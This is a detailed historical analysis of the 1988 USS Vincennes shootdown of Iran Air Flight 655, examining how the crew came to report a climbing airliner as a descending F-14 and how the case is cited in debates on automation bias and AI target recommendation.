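# The USS Vincennes shootdown of Iran Air 655 and its use in debates on AI target recommendation

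## The shootdown of Iran Air 655 and the ship that fired

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with two surface-to-air missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was on a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. The cruiser's crew had mistaken it, an Airbus A300 climbing along a civil air route, for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming in to attack.

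Most of the public evidence about the minutes before the launch comes from one document, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and submitted what is usually called the Fogarty report on 28 July 1988. Two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, then added endorsements that differ from each other on some points. Fogarty's team had unusually good evidence because the ship's computers had recorded radar data and most operators' button presses on magnetic tape, so analysts could compare that record with what the sailors remembered. However, the tapes did not record what the captain and his two most senior advisers did at their own consoles.

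### The Gulf in the summer of 1988

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. The tanker war began in 1984, when Iraq started attacking ships to cut off Iran's oil income and Iran responded by attacking ships too. In 1987 the United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had taken the American flag. Iraqi forces mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark that May, and the United States then revised its rules on when its captains could fire. Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarized the new guidance in his endorsement, saying that commanders did not have to wait until they were shot at.

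In April 1988 an Iranian mine badly damaged another American frigate. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in retaliation, and on the day of the attack Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civil aircraft. Iran later moved F-14s there as well. The naval historian Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that there were three, and that no intelligence showed Iran had fitted them to attack ships, although analysts thought it possible. Commanders told the crew of the Vincennes to expect retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, and there were warnings of an unusual attack over the July 4 weekend. The ship had never been in combat and had left for the Gulf on five days' notice, missing two of the exercises that normally came before such a deployment.

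The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 0647Z (10:17 a.m. local time; Z marks Greenwich time). Iranian gunboats had been challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and at 0615Z the crew of the cruiser's helicopter reported that one group had fired on them. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery pursued the boats and opened fire at 0643Z. The chase took the cruiser into Iranian territorial waters, and some fellow officers later criticized its captain for this.

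### What Aegis did and what it left to people

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combined radar, computers, displays and missile control. When its radar detected an object, the computer opened a track, a record with a number, position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. Aegis updated each track continuously, sent it to other ships over a data link and displayed it to the crew. Once the crew ordered an engagement, Aegis guided the missiles. Aegis also sent IFF ("identification friend or foe") queries, radio signals that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered with Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight.

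People had to work out what kind of aircraft a track represented. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being ...". The ship's radar operators could not judge the size of a contact, so they could not use size to tell a wide-bodied airliner from a fighter.

The computer could sometimes assign an identity by rule. According to the Fogarty report, one rule active that day marked certain unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 was far below both limits, climbing towards 14,000 feet at less than 400 knots. A sailor following a standing order gave the airliner its first identity, "unknown, assumed enemy", as it crossed the coast.

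Each operator's console had a character read-out, a small text display that gave the altitude and other data for one selected track. The captain and senior officers mainly watched four large screens, each about a metre square, which showed maps with symbols for ships and aircraft, lines for course and speed, and short labels that an operator could type in. These screens did not show altitude. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and he thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

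### The crew in the combat information center

Captain Will Rogers directed the fight from the combat information center, the room where the crew reads the sensor data. Two enlisted specialists were among those reporting on the aircraft. The identification supervisor queried its transponder and announced that it was an F-14. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, repeatedly reported that it was descending.

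Two officers shared the work of air defense. The ship's air-warfare coordinator ran the Vincennes's own air-defense consoles, though he had not completed the formal qualification for that post. The force air-warfare officer, call sign "GW", sat beside Rogers and followed the air picture for the American ships in the area. Rogers relied on GW for advice about air threats. GW also spoke for the ship on the radio link to the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, and had to report the surface battle as well as the air picture. Rogers had introduced this arrangement for the Gulf deployment, and the crew had practised it on the way there.

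### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late. The missile hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after radar first detected the plane. The altitudes below come from the ship's data, and distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time (Z) | Distance | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 ft | Aegis detects the aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas |
| 0649 | 40 | about 4,000 ft | The crew sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
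| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Warnings begin on the civil distress frequency; the identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 0651 | about 28 | about 7,000 ft | GW tells Less's staff that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles; they concur but want a warning first |
| 0652 | 20 | about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds his fire and the warnings continue |
| 0653 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 ft | The frigate USS Sides sends the last civil-frequency warning; reports of a descent begin to reach Rogers |
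| 0654:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 0654:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship, and the second follows a second later |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 based on a Mode II code that Aegis never recorded for it. Once the identification had spread through the room, almost nobody challenged it. At about 0651Z, one officer who was watching the aircraft's altitude slowly rise jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Around the same time, the crew was dealing with a shell stuck in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

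Sources disagree about the number of radio warnings. Fogarty's summary gives nine, Cox gives ten, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* gives twelve. Their wording probably matters more. On the military frequency, the Vincennes called an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would take to mean him. On the civil frequency, it called an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft and gave a course and speed. None of the Vincennes warnings that Fogarty's team transcribed included the transponder code, the one detail that would have singled out Flight 655. The Sides did mention the code, about a minute before the launch. Fogarty concluded that the pilot, busy with the climb and with talking to two control centers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

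After Rogers turned the key, other crew members still had to act before the missiles could launch. By the time he turned it, an operator had pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than twenty times without getting authorization, because the ship's air-warfare coordinator had not completed the sequence on his console. The coordinator pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The operator then gave the final authorization to fire at 0654:19Z, and the first missile left three seconds later.

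In those same seconds, the airliner's pilot was making a routine position report and telling controllers that he was climbing through 12,000 feet. His last transmission came eleven seconds before the launch, according to Iran's *Memorial* (1990), a legal submission to the International Court of Justice. Rogers had turned the key six seconds before that transmission. By Iran's count, 65 of the passengers were children or infants.

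### The first official account

The Vincennes reported at 0719Z that it had shot down an F-14. A fuller report from the ship later that day described an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, flying at 445 knots and transmitting a military code.

Washington's first public account was much the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told the public that the aircraft was doing more than 500 miles an hour, that it was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, that it was outside its normal air corridor, and that electronic signals marked it as an F-14. Since 445 knots is about 512 miles an hour, Crowe was very likely passing on what the crew had reported. He also said the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong.

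Fogarty's team corrected all four errors about the aircraft, each of which had made the airliner look more like an attacking fighter. Its speed at impact was 383 knots, or about 440 miles an hour, which is ordinary for a climbing Airbus. It had climbed continuously since take-off. It was well inside the twenty-mile-wide corridor, a little over three nautical miles from the centerline. Aegis had recorded only the civil code from it.

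Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, released an unclassified version of the report on 19 August 1988. They accepted that the crew had made mistakes but found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner take off into the middle of a gunfight.

### Iran's case, the ICAO inquiry and the settlement

Iran rejected the American account from the start. Its *Memorial* argued that the US warships had not misidentified the aircraft, that the Vincennes had intruded into Iranian waters to fire on a plane in Iranian airspace, and that the shootdown was an international crime. Iran had first gone to the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose Council ordered a fact-finding inquiry on 14 July 1988, according to *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). In March 1989 the Council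 deplored the plane's accidental destruction, which it attributed to "errors in identification", but declined to condemn the United States. Iran's prime minister denounced that decision in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Iran also complained that the ICAO investigators had taken much of their material from the censored Fogarty report without being able to corroborate it. This is a fair criticism of the second inquiry's independence, but it does not by itself show that the shootdown was deliberate.

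Iran brought its case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989, but the two governments settled before the judges ruled on who was right. The International Court of Justice (1996) closed the case on 22 February 1996. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States recorded its deep regret and agreed to pay $131.8 million. Of that, $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The total also covered money from Iranian bank claims, according to papers of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

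### Three terms from the argument about AI

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output when it should be followed. Neither term applies to a person who follows good recommendations and overrules bad ones.

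AI target recommendation software identifies, nominates or ranks targets for a person to approve. People debating it often cite Flight 655 because the ship's computer had the correct altitude while the crew acted on a false one, and anyone can use the tapes to compare the two almost second by second. Some say the crew trusted its computer too much, while others say it disregarded what the computer had recorded.

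## How a climbing aircraft was reported as descending

Crowe called the misreading of altitude "by far the most puzzling mistake" of the morning. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation, he admitted that Fogarty's team had not reconciled it with the data. The team suggested that the tactical information coordinator may have read the aircraft's range as its altitude, that his expectations may have distorted what he saw, and that at least one sailor seemed to have remembered the altitude of the falling wreck. Later writers added that the crew may have confused two track numbers. Some of these explanations are compatible, because some concern what people said before the launch and others what they remembered afterwards.

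### The record and the recollections

The evidence that the airliner was climbing is very good. The ship's radar measured its altitude, and the airliner's transponder separately reported it in reply to the ship's queries. Both readings rose from take-off onwards. The radar put the plane at 13,500 feet when the first missile hit, and the last transponder reading, two or three seconds earlier, was 12,900 feet. The head of the Navy office that analyzed the tapes said his analysts had never worked with better data.

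The crew's consoles displayed the same figures. Sailors often read out the aircraft's speed and altitude in radio warnings, and Fogarty's team had recordings of these. The sailors gave altitudes of 4,000 feet at 40 miles, 7,000 feet at about 30 miles and 10,000 feet at 20 miles, all consistent with the tapes.

The table compares the recorded figures with what sailors on the Vincennes told the investigators later that July. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

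| Distance | Recorded altitude | Recorded speed | Recalled altitude and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 38 | about 4,000 ft | about 300 knots | GW: 9,800 ft |
| 30 | about 7,000 ft | about 350 knots | Ship's air-warfare coordinator: 8,000 to 9,000 ft |
| 25 | 8,400 ft | about 360 knots | Radio talker, military frequency: 12,000 ft |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | about 360 knots | Combat systems coordinator: 10,300 ft |
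| 20 | about 10,000 ft | 360 knots | Air control supervisor: 9,000 ft |
| 16 to 15 | 11,000 to 11,400 ft | 371 to 382 knots | Tactical information coordinator: 11,000 ft. Air control supervisor: 7,700 ft. Radio talker, civil frequency: 7,800 ft, 450 knots |
| 12 to 10 (launch) | 12,370 to 12,950 ft | 380 to 385 knots | Tactical information coordinator: 10,000 ft, descending. Identification supervisor: 7,800 ft, descending, 445 knots. Radio talker, military frequency: 7,800 ft. Ship's air-warfare coordinator: 6,000 to 7,000 ft |
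| 8 (impact) | 13,500 ft | 383 knots | Missile system supervisor: 7,000 ft at 6 miles. Air control supervisor: 7,800 ft at 6 miles |

The sailors' errors about altitude changed direction as the aircraft came closer. When it was more than 20 miles away, they remembered it as higher than it was, in GW's case by more than 5,000 feet. When it was within 16 miles, most of them remembered it as much lower than it was. Together, the remembered altitudes are those of an aircraft that started high and descended.

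The testimony of the sailor who gave the warnings on the military frequency can be checked against recordings of those warnings. He testified that the aircraft peaked at 12,000 feet, 25 miles out, and then began to descend. On the recordings he gives its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000. He also remembered broadcasting speeds about 100 knots lower than those his colleague gave on the civil frequency, but the two men's figures were never more than 13 knots apart. In his last warning, at about the moment Rogers turned the key, he gave the correct speed, 385 knots. Yet he told the investigators that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away: "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

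The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, were watching the same aircraft and had heard the Vincennes call it an F-14. Several of them gave the investigators altitudes, and all described a climb. The captain and two of his sailors remembered the aircraft at about 11,000 feet near the end of its flight, close to the recorded altitude. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in the gunfight, but it makes a fault in the shared radar picture very unlikely.

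The reports that the airliner was speeding up were correct, though the reported speed of 445 to 450 knots was too high. The plane accelerated from 232 knots at 44 miles to 385 knots when the Vincennes fired, as airliners do while climbing.

### When the false reports began

Fogarty concluded that the ranges and altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 0653:45Z. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05Z, which leaves 20 seconds for the false reports. Crowe put the interval at 20 to 30 seconds.

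Crist's endorsement implies a longer period. He wrote that GW told Rogers "in the final minute and forty seconds" that the aircraft had turned to attack and was descending rapidly. If that period ended at the launch, it began when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Fogarty's summary is even less precise, placing reports of falling range and altitude somewhere in the last 3 minutes 45 seconds.

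A few sailors remembered an earlier descent. The missile system supervisor recalled the altitude falling at 20 miles, and the radio talker on the military frequency said it began falling between 25 and 20 miles. But the talker's own recorded warnings contradict his memory. The tactical information coordinator remembered a correct altitude at 15 miles and no fall before the aircraft was 11 miles away. Fogarty's timing is therefore probably more accurate, though it rests on testimony as well as the tapes.

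The coordinator testified that he reported a declining altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the airliner was about 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key, and it reached 11 miles several seconds later. If the coordinator remembered his ranges correctly, his first false report came too late to affect the decision. Rogers and GW both testified that they had heard of a descent before then, so the coordinator's ranges were probably wrong by a mile or more.

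### Range read as altitude

Fogarty thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had mixed up range and altitude. He suggested that the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or misread his character read-out, which showed both numbers.

The arithmetic supports this idea better than Fogarty's brief mention of it suggests. If the coordinator read the range in miles as the altitude in thousands of feet, he would have reported 11,000 feet at 11 miles, 10,000 feet at 10 miles and 9,000 feet at 9 miles. That is a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate of descent that Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports.

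It also closely fits the coordinator's account. He remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, which was about right. He remembered no change in altitude until 11 miles, although the aircraft had climbed by more than 1,000 feet. He then remembered it descending, and being at 10,000 feet and 10 miles away when the ship fired its missiles. The recorded altitude then was 12,950 feet.

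Confusing range with altitude would also explain why the error started when it did. At 40 miles the aircraft was at 4,000 feet, and at 30 miles it was at 7,000. Anyone who mixed up the two numbers then would have reported a sudden jump to 40,000 or 30,000 feet, and somebody would surely have noticed. At 12 miles the aircraft was at a little over 12,000 feet, so the coordinator could have switched from altitude to range without seeing a jump. After that, the falling range would have looked like a descent while the aircraft kept climbing.

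Of Fogarty's two versions, the misreading is more likely, because the coordinator himself testified that he had reported a declining altitude, and a mistake by his listeners would not explain that. Still, they could have misheard him. From 15 miles onwards he gave range updates whenever he found a gap on the internal voice circuit, and a bare "eleven" or "ten" could have passed for an altitude. The circuit was so crowded that it was hard to get information across, and at one point the crew had to switch to another because the first had degraded.

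Crist rejected any explanation based on the display. He argued that the coordinator could not have been reporting from his character read-out, because it would have shown the altitude rising. This is a good argument against his having read the altitude figure, but it doesn't apply if he was reading the range, which was on the same display and was falling.

Crist preferred scenario fulfillment, the idea that the coordinator's mind rejected data that did not fit an attacking F-14. Expectation would explain why the error made the aircraft seem more threatening and why he did not catch it, but not the particular numbers he reported, since a man who expected an attack might have reported any rate of descent. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who expects a dive is less likely to question a falling number.

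The swap cannot explain the memories of 7,800 feet at 10 miles or a speed of 445 knots. It also cannot explain a remembered descent at 20 to 25 miles, because it would have given altitudes of 20,000 feet or more at that range, and nobody remembered those.

### Track 4474

Track numbers let people on different ships refer to the same aircraft over the data link. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. The Sides had detected it separately and reported it over the link as 4131. At 0648Z Aegis matched the two tracks, kept the number 4131 and sent the other ships a message to drop 4474.

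Three minutes later, at 0651Z, the British warship HMS Manchester, about 150 miles away, joined the link and reused the old number, 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When an operator on the Vincennes looked at this track at 0652Z, the jet was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The censored public copy of the US Department of Defense report includes this reading and the airliner's first number, but omits the entries showing how both aircraft came to be given the same number.

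Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could therefore have asked about that track and received a correct answer about a different plane. Cox writes that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet on its way down to its carrier. Roberts and Dotterway (1995) had already examined the idea at the Naval Postgraduate School in *The vincennes incident*. They are more cautious than Cox, calling the swapped numbers "one possible explanation" and using the unclassified data from Fogarty's investigation to explore how far the swap could have contributed.

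Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover problem" had occurred on the data link because the analysts had found no time at which the number 4131 belonged to two aircraft at once. This does not rule out the hypothesis about 4474, which belonged first to the airliner and later to the jet. A person could have used the airliner's old number even if the link was working correctly, just as a caller who does not know that a telephone number has been reassigned will reach a stranger.

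Two pieces of evidence support a mix-up. One is that the operator looked at 4474 for five seconds. The same console had followed the airliner under that number a few minutes earlier. The operator may just have been checking a new friendly aircraft, but the tapes would show the same thing if the operator had been looking for the airliner under its old number.

Two of the speeds that sailors remembered also fit a confusion with the jet. The civil-frequency radio talker remembered 450 knots, and the identification supervisor remembered 445, the figure in the ship's own report that evening. The jet was flying at 448 knots, while the airliner never exceeded 385 before the missiles hit. The match is striking, but the sailors' memories for speed were generally poor. One man on the Sides remembered the airliner doing 480 knots soon after take-off, when its recorded speed was 232. Confusion with the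 jet could not explain that error, because the Manchester had not yet joined the link.

The timing is a more serious problem. The Manchester left the link at 0652Z, and the Vincennes's system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it. The number was therefore gone by about 0653:45Z at the latest, and probably earlier, since the investigators placed this entry among events at 25 to 22 miles. Fogarty's timing puts the start of the false altitude reports after that. Anyone who asked about 4474 during those last seconds would have found no such track.

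The mix-up is more plausible if the first report of a descent came earlier, as Crist's endorsement implies. Cox also places Rogers's question when the airliner was closing at 360 knots, its recorded speed at 0652Z. But Fogarty's time line does not include the exchange, and it gives only one altitude for the jet, so it cannot confirm that the jet was descending. Cox lists the investigation and *The Twilight War*, a 2012 history by David Crist, as his sources.

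There is also little reason to think that the coordinator confused the two track numbers. He remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was more than 30 miles away. At 0651Z, on a recorded radio circuit, he reported 4131 to the aircraft carrier Forrestal as an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. Someone else on the Vincennes may well have confused the numbers, which could explain the 450 knots. The range swap better explains the coordinator's reports in the final seconds.

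### The falling wreck

Several sailors reported an altitude of 7,800 feet or very close to it, as did the report the Vincennes sent that evening. Neither the range swap nor the jet's single recorded altitude explains that figure. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet twice, first while climbing about 27 miles from the ship and again after the missiles had hit.

Aegis kept tracking the wreckage as it fell. It recorded 10,500 feet at 0655:04Z, 8,300 feet ten seconds later and 6,500 feet ten seconds after that. The air control supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles, but Fogarty concluded that he was remembering the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The recorded altitudes imply that the wreckage passed 7,800 feet within about a second of that time.

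Fogarty applied the explanation only to this one man, but it probably covers others too. The missile system supervisor and another operator both remembered 7,000 feet at 6 miles. The first missile hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, so it never came as close as 6 miles intact, and both men must have been remembering the wreck or have got the distance wrong. The identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at about a minute from the launch, and the wreck fell through that height 54 seconds after the launch. Operators still following the track would have seen the right aircraft really descending, and very steeply. They only had to misplace that memory by a minute or so to recall the descent as part of the attack.

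The crew also had time to influence one another. One sailor remembered hearing the figure of 7,800 feet after the shot. The ship's official report that day included the figure, and Fogarty's team did not begin interviewing the crew until 6 July.

The airliner's civil transponder code shows how an error could spread. The identification supervisor and the air control supervisor both remembered it as 6675, and the ship's report gave the same number, but the tapes recorded 6760 throughout. Fogarty blamed imperfect recall. Two people are unlikely to misremember a code the same way by chance, so they probably had a common source, such as a conversation, a written note or a stray reading on one console.

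Sailors may have later spoken of 7,800 feet because of their memories of the wreck, but that would not explain what Rogers heard before he turned the key. The radar system controller remembered hearing, when the aircraft was 12 miles away, that it had lost height. His console did not display altitude, so someone else must have told him. GW said that he had heard continuous reports of a declining altitude from people he considered reliable. Rogers also listed the reported descent among his reasons for firing. These are also memories, and some may be misplaced in time, but it seems unlikely that all of them are.

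### What no record can settle

The Vincennes recorded its external radio circuits, but the list of recorded circuits in the US Department of Defense report does not include the internal ones on which the coordinator spoke. So nobody can check whether he said "altitude ten thousand" or only "ten", or when he first said it. A recording would probably have shown which of Fogarty's two versions of the range swap was right, and it would have shown whether anyone asked about 4474 over those circuits.

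The tapes also do not show what Rogers and GW had on their consoles, because analysts could not extract data from that part of the system. No record survives of whether GW ever called up 4474. Crist wrote that Rogers kept his own console on the Iranian boats throughout and relied on what others told him about the aircraft.

Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but he could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. They may have seen something on their own displays, or they may have heard the coordinator, who was shouting by the end. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

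## Scenario fulfillment as an explanation

By mid-July 1988 Fogarty had tapes showing the aircraft climbing, but sailors had testified that they remembered it descending. He asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to come to Bahrain, where his team was working, to judge whether conditions on the ship had affected the crew's ability to perceive and pass on the data in front of them. They arrived after the formal hearings had closed on 19 July. The phrase "scenario fulfillment" comes from their written statement, which Fogarty used in the report he submitted on 28 July.

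*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) adds detail, mostly from the memoir Rogers published that year. Commander John Mateczun led the medical team, which had planned to stay for up to thirty days but left on 7 August after three days with Rogers and his crew. Fogarty's report is dated 28 July, so if the August date is right, the experts gave him their diagnosis before that visit. They may have met some of the sailors earlier, but they probably relied heavily on interviews that others had conducted.

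### From expectation to distortion

The experts' account begins with the expectation of an attack. GW admitted that several things had influenced his judgment, including the warning about the July 4 weekend, the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the gunfight then under way. He was also watching an Iranian P-3 patrol plane about 60 miles to the west, which he thought might be guiding an attacker towards the ship. The P-3's crew had answered a radio challenge and promised to stay away. The day before, the USS Halsey had warned off an Iranian F-14.

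The identification supervisor then saw one ambiguous cue, a Mode II code of 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent it. The tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III code, but he remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty wrote that the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow in an unconscious attempt" to make the evidence fit a preconceived scenario. On this view, the coordinator expected an attacking fighter to dive, so he perceived a dive, or at least reported one, without meaning to deceive anyone.

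Fogarty's account also had a social element that later summaries often leave out. The coordinator thought the ship's air-warfare coordinator was inexperienced and weak, so he began to act as a leader himself, and everyone then accepted his reports. His distorted reading would have mattered much less if someone above him had been checking it.

Fogarty made all these claims cautiously, writing that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role" and that the coordinator's reports "could have influenced" the decision to fire. One of the experts was just as cautious, writing that scenario fulfillment "could seem as applying in this case" and that the mind "may reject incongruent data". Crist quoted both phrases but called the experts' account the most reasonable explanation in the report.

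### A stronger claim than confirmation bias

Scenario fulfillment resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favor. The reasons Rogers gave for firing show signs of this. The ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, which might have suggested it was not a fighter, but Rogers noted that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. He also thought airliners kept exactly to the centerline of their corridor, because those his crew had watched before had done so. An aircraft a few miles off the line therefore looked suspicious to him.

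However, according to Crist, Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because he had no electronic evidence that the aircraft was a fighter. That delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that he explained away everything that did not fit an attack.

The coordinator's error was also of a different kind because, unlike radio silence or a slightly unusual course, an altitude of 12,000 feet on a display is not open to interpretation. The experts were suggesting that expectation had changed how a trained man read or reported that number. This can happen, but establishing it takes more evidence than establishing a biased interpretation.

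### Counting one cue three times

A crew can also become far too confident without anyone misreading a display. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 fighters and 900 airliners approach a ship. An operator sees a military code from half of the fighters and, because of stray signals, from 5% of the airliners. He is therefore ten times more likely to see the code from a fighter than from an airliner.

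He will see the code from 50 fighters and 45 airliners, so when it appears, the probability of a fighter is 50 out of 95, or about 53%. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. The prior odds of a fighter are 1 to 9, and the code multiplies them by ten, which gives 10 to 9.

If the captain hears "F-14" from three sailors and treats each report as separate evidence, he multiplies the odds by ten three times.

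| Times the captain counts the cue | Odds of a fighter | Probability of a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Once | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Twice | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| Three times | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

The last figure is correct only if each sailor took a separate reading and their errors were unrelated. If two of them are repeating the first man, they would say "F-14" whatever the aircraft was, so their reports add no evidence and the correct figure is still 53%.

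Something like this may have happened on the Vincennes. The identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuits. Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen displays, GW reported an F-14 to the task force commander's staff, and the coordinator reported one to other ships. Several sailors also believed the ship's signals-intelligence room had identified an F-14. Fogarty thought it probably had, but the sailor on duty there denied it. When GW later listed his reasons for treating the aircraft as a threat, he included that it had been reported as an F-14 and that the signals room had not contradicted this.

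The ship's air-warfare coordinator and an air controller both remembered seeing the Mode II code themselves, rather than only hearing it from others. That would have given the identification some independent support, but the main computer never recorded the code for the airliner, and both men gave their accounts after the crew had had days to discuss it.

The same reasoning applies to the four sailors who believed the aircraft was descending, since Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. If three of them were relying on the coordinator, their four reports gave Rogers only one man's reading.

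Scenario fulfillment makes the double counting worse. If the coordinator reported a dive because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, his report would seem to confirm the belief that had produced it. Rogers listed the Mode II code and the falling altitude as separate reasons for firing, but on the experts' account, the code had led to the report of falling altitude.

### The psychologists in Congress

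On 6 October 1988 a panel of the House Armed Services Committee heard from five psychologists representing the American Psychological Association. Roberts names them as Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic. *COSSA Washington Update* (Silver, Daly and Styles, 1988), a newsletter published two weeks later, summarizes what four of them said.

Nisbett, of the University of Michigan, spoke most directly about the altitude, calling the belief that the airliner was descending the most striking error described in the report. He noted that the investigators seemed to blame expectations of an attack, and said that this was "certainly consistent with psychological research on judgment". This is a modest claim, since an explanation can be consistent with research and still be wrong about a particular case.

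Helmreich, of the University of Texas, focused more on the team. He pointed to failures in crew coordination and in passing on information, and he wanted more research on selecting people for critical team roles. Slovic, of the University of Oregon, complained that the military made little use of what psychologists already knew about decisions under stress and seemed unwilling to pay for more research. Stephen Zornetzer of the Office of Naval Research disagreed and told the committee that every branch of the military understood the importance of human factors.

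Pew, who worked for the technology company BBN, was talking about automated systems in general when he warned that operators may "regard the computer's recommendation as more authoritative than is warranted". He was describing automation bias, which does not fit the altitude error well because the Vincennes's computer was displaying a climb.

Roberts criticizes later uses of the psychologists' testimony. The psychologists had based their conclusions on the Fogarty report and its endorsements, which contained only a tentative diagnosis. Yet the association's newsletter reported that predictable failures of judgment under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. Congress later funded a Navy research program on decisions under stress, and researchers in that program cited the Vincennes as an example of the effects of stress.

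The diagnosis appears in Fogarty's report, Crist's endorsement, the psychologists' testimony and later research papers, but all of them rely on the same short statement by two medical experts for what happened to the coordinator. A reader may mistake them for four separate sources, which resembles the double counting in the worked example. The psychologists' independent knowledge of how people generally behave makes the diagnosis more plausible, but they offered no new evidence about the coordinator.

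### Klein's objection

One of those later researchers, the psychologist Gary Klein, came to doubt that bias explained the case. Klein studied how experienced people, such as fire commanders, make decisions quickly. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) brought together much of this research, including his model of "recognition-primed" decisions. According to the model, experts recognize a situation as a familiar type, so they know what to expect, which cues to watch and what usually works. They then imagine carrying out the usual action and go ahead if they foresee no problem, so they rarely compare a list of options. If events do not match their expectations, they reconsider what type of situation they are in.

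In this model, expectation is a normal part of skill. A sailor who did not know what an attack looks like would be useless in the combat information center. The question is then why the crew, expecting a diving fighter, did not look again when the aircraft was climbing.

Klein discussed the shootdown in his book *Sources of Power*. A reader's summary, *"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007), gives his main argument, that expectancy bias "explains too much". Klein imagined that the Vincennes had held its fire and the aircraft had been an attacking fighter. Critics could then have blamed bias again, this time for leading the crew to ignore how often such aircraft turned out to be military.

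He had figures to support this. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged presumed enemy aircraft 150 times. More than 80% of those aircraft were Iranian military planes and only 1.3%, or about two, were airliners, so the crew's suspicion was not obviously irrational.

These 150 aircraft were not a fair sample of the traffic, though, because ships challenged aircraft that already seemed suspicious. Fogarty put commercial flights in the Gulf at more than 1,000 a week. An officer who judges by the aircraft ships usually challenge will start with a low probability of an airliner, much lower than one based on the aircraft that usually fly along that route. An Iranian military plane was also not necessarily an attacker. The crew of the Iranian P-3 that morning stayed away, as they had promised.

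Klein's argument works well against anyone who calls whatever went wrong "bias". It is weaker against the experts' version, because the crew's expectation was on record before the airliner took off. If a crew is known to expect an attack, scenario fulfillment predicts that its errors will make an aircraft look more threatening. A crew that expected an attack but reported a diving fighter as a climbing airliner would be evidence against that explanation.

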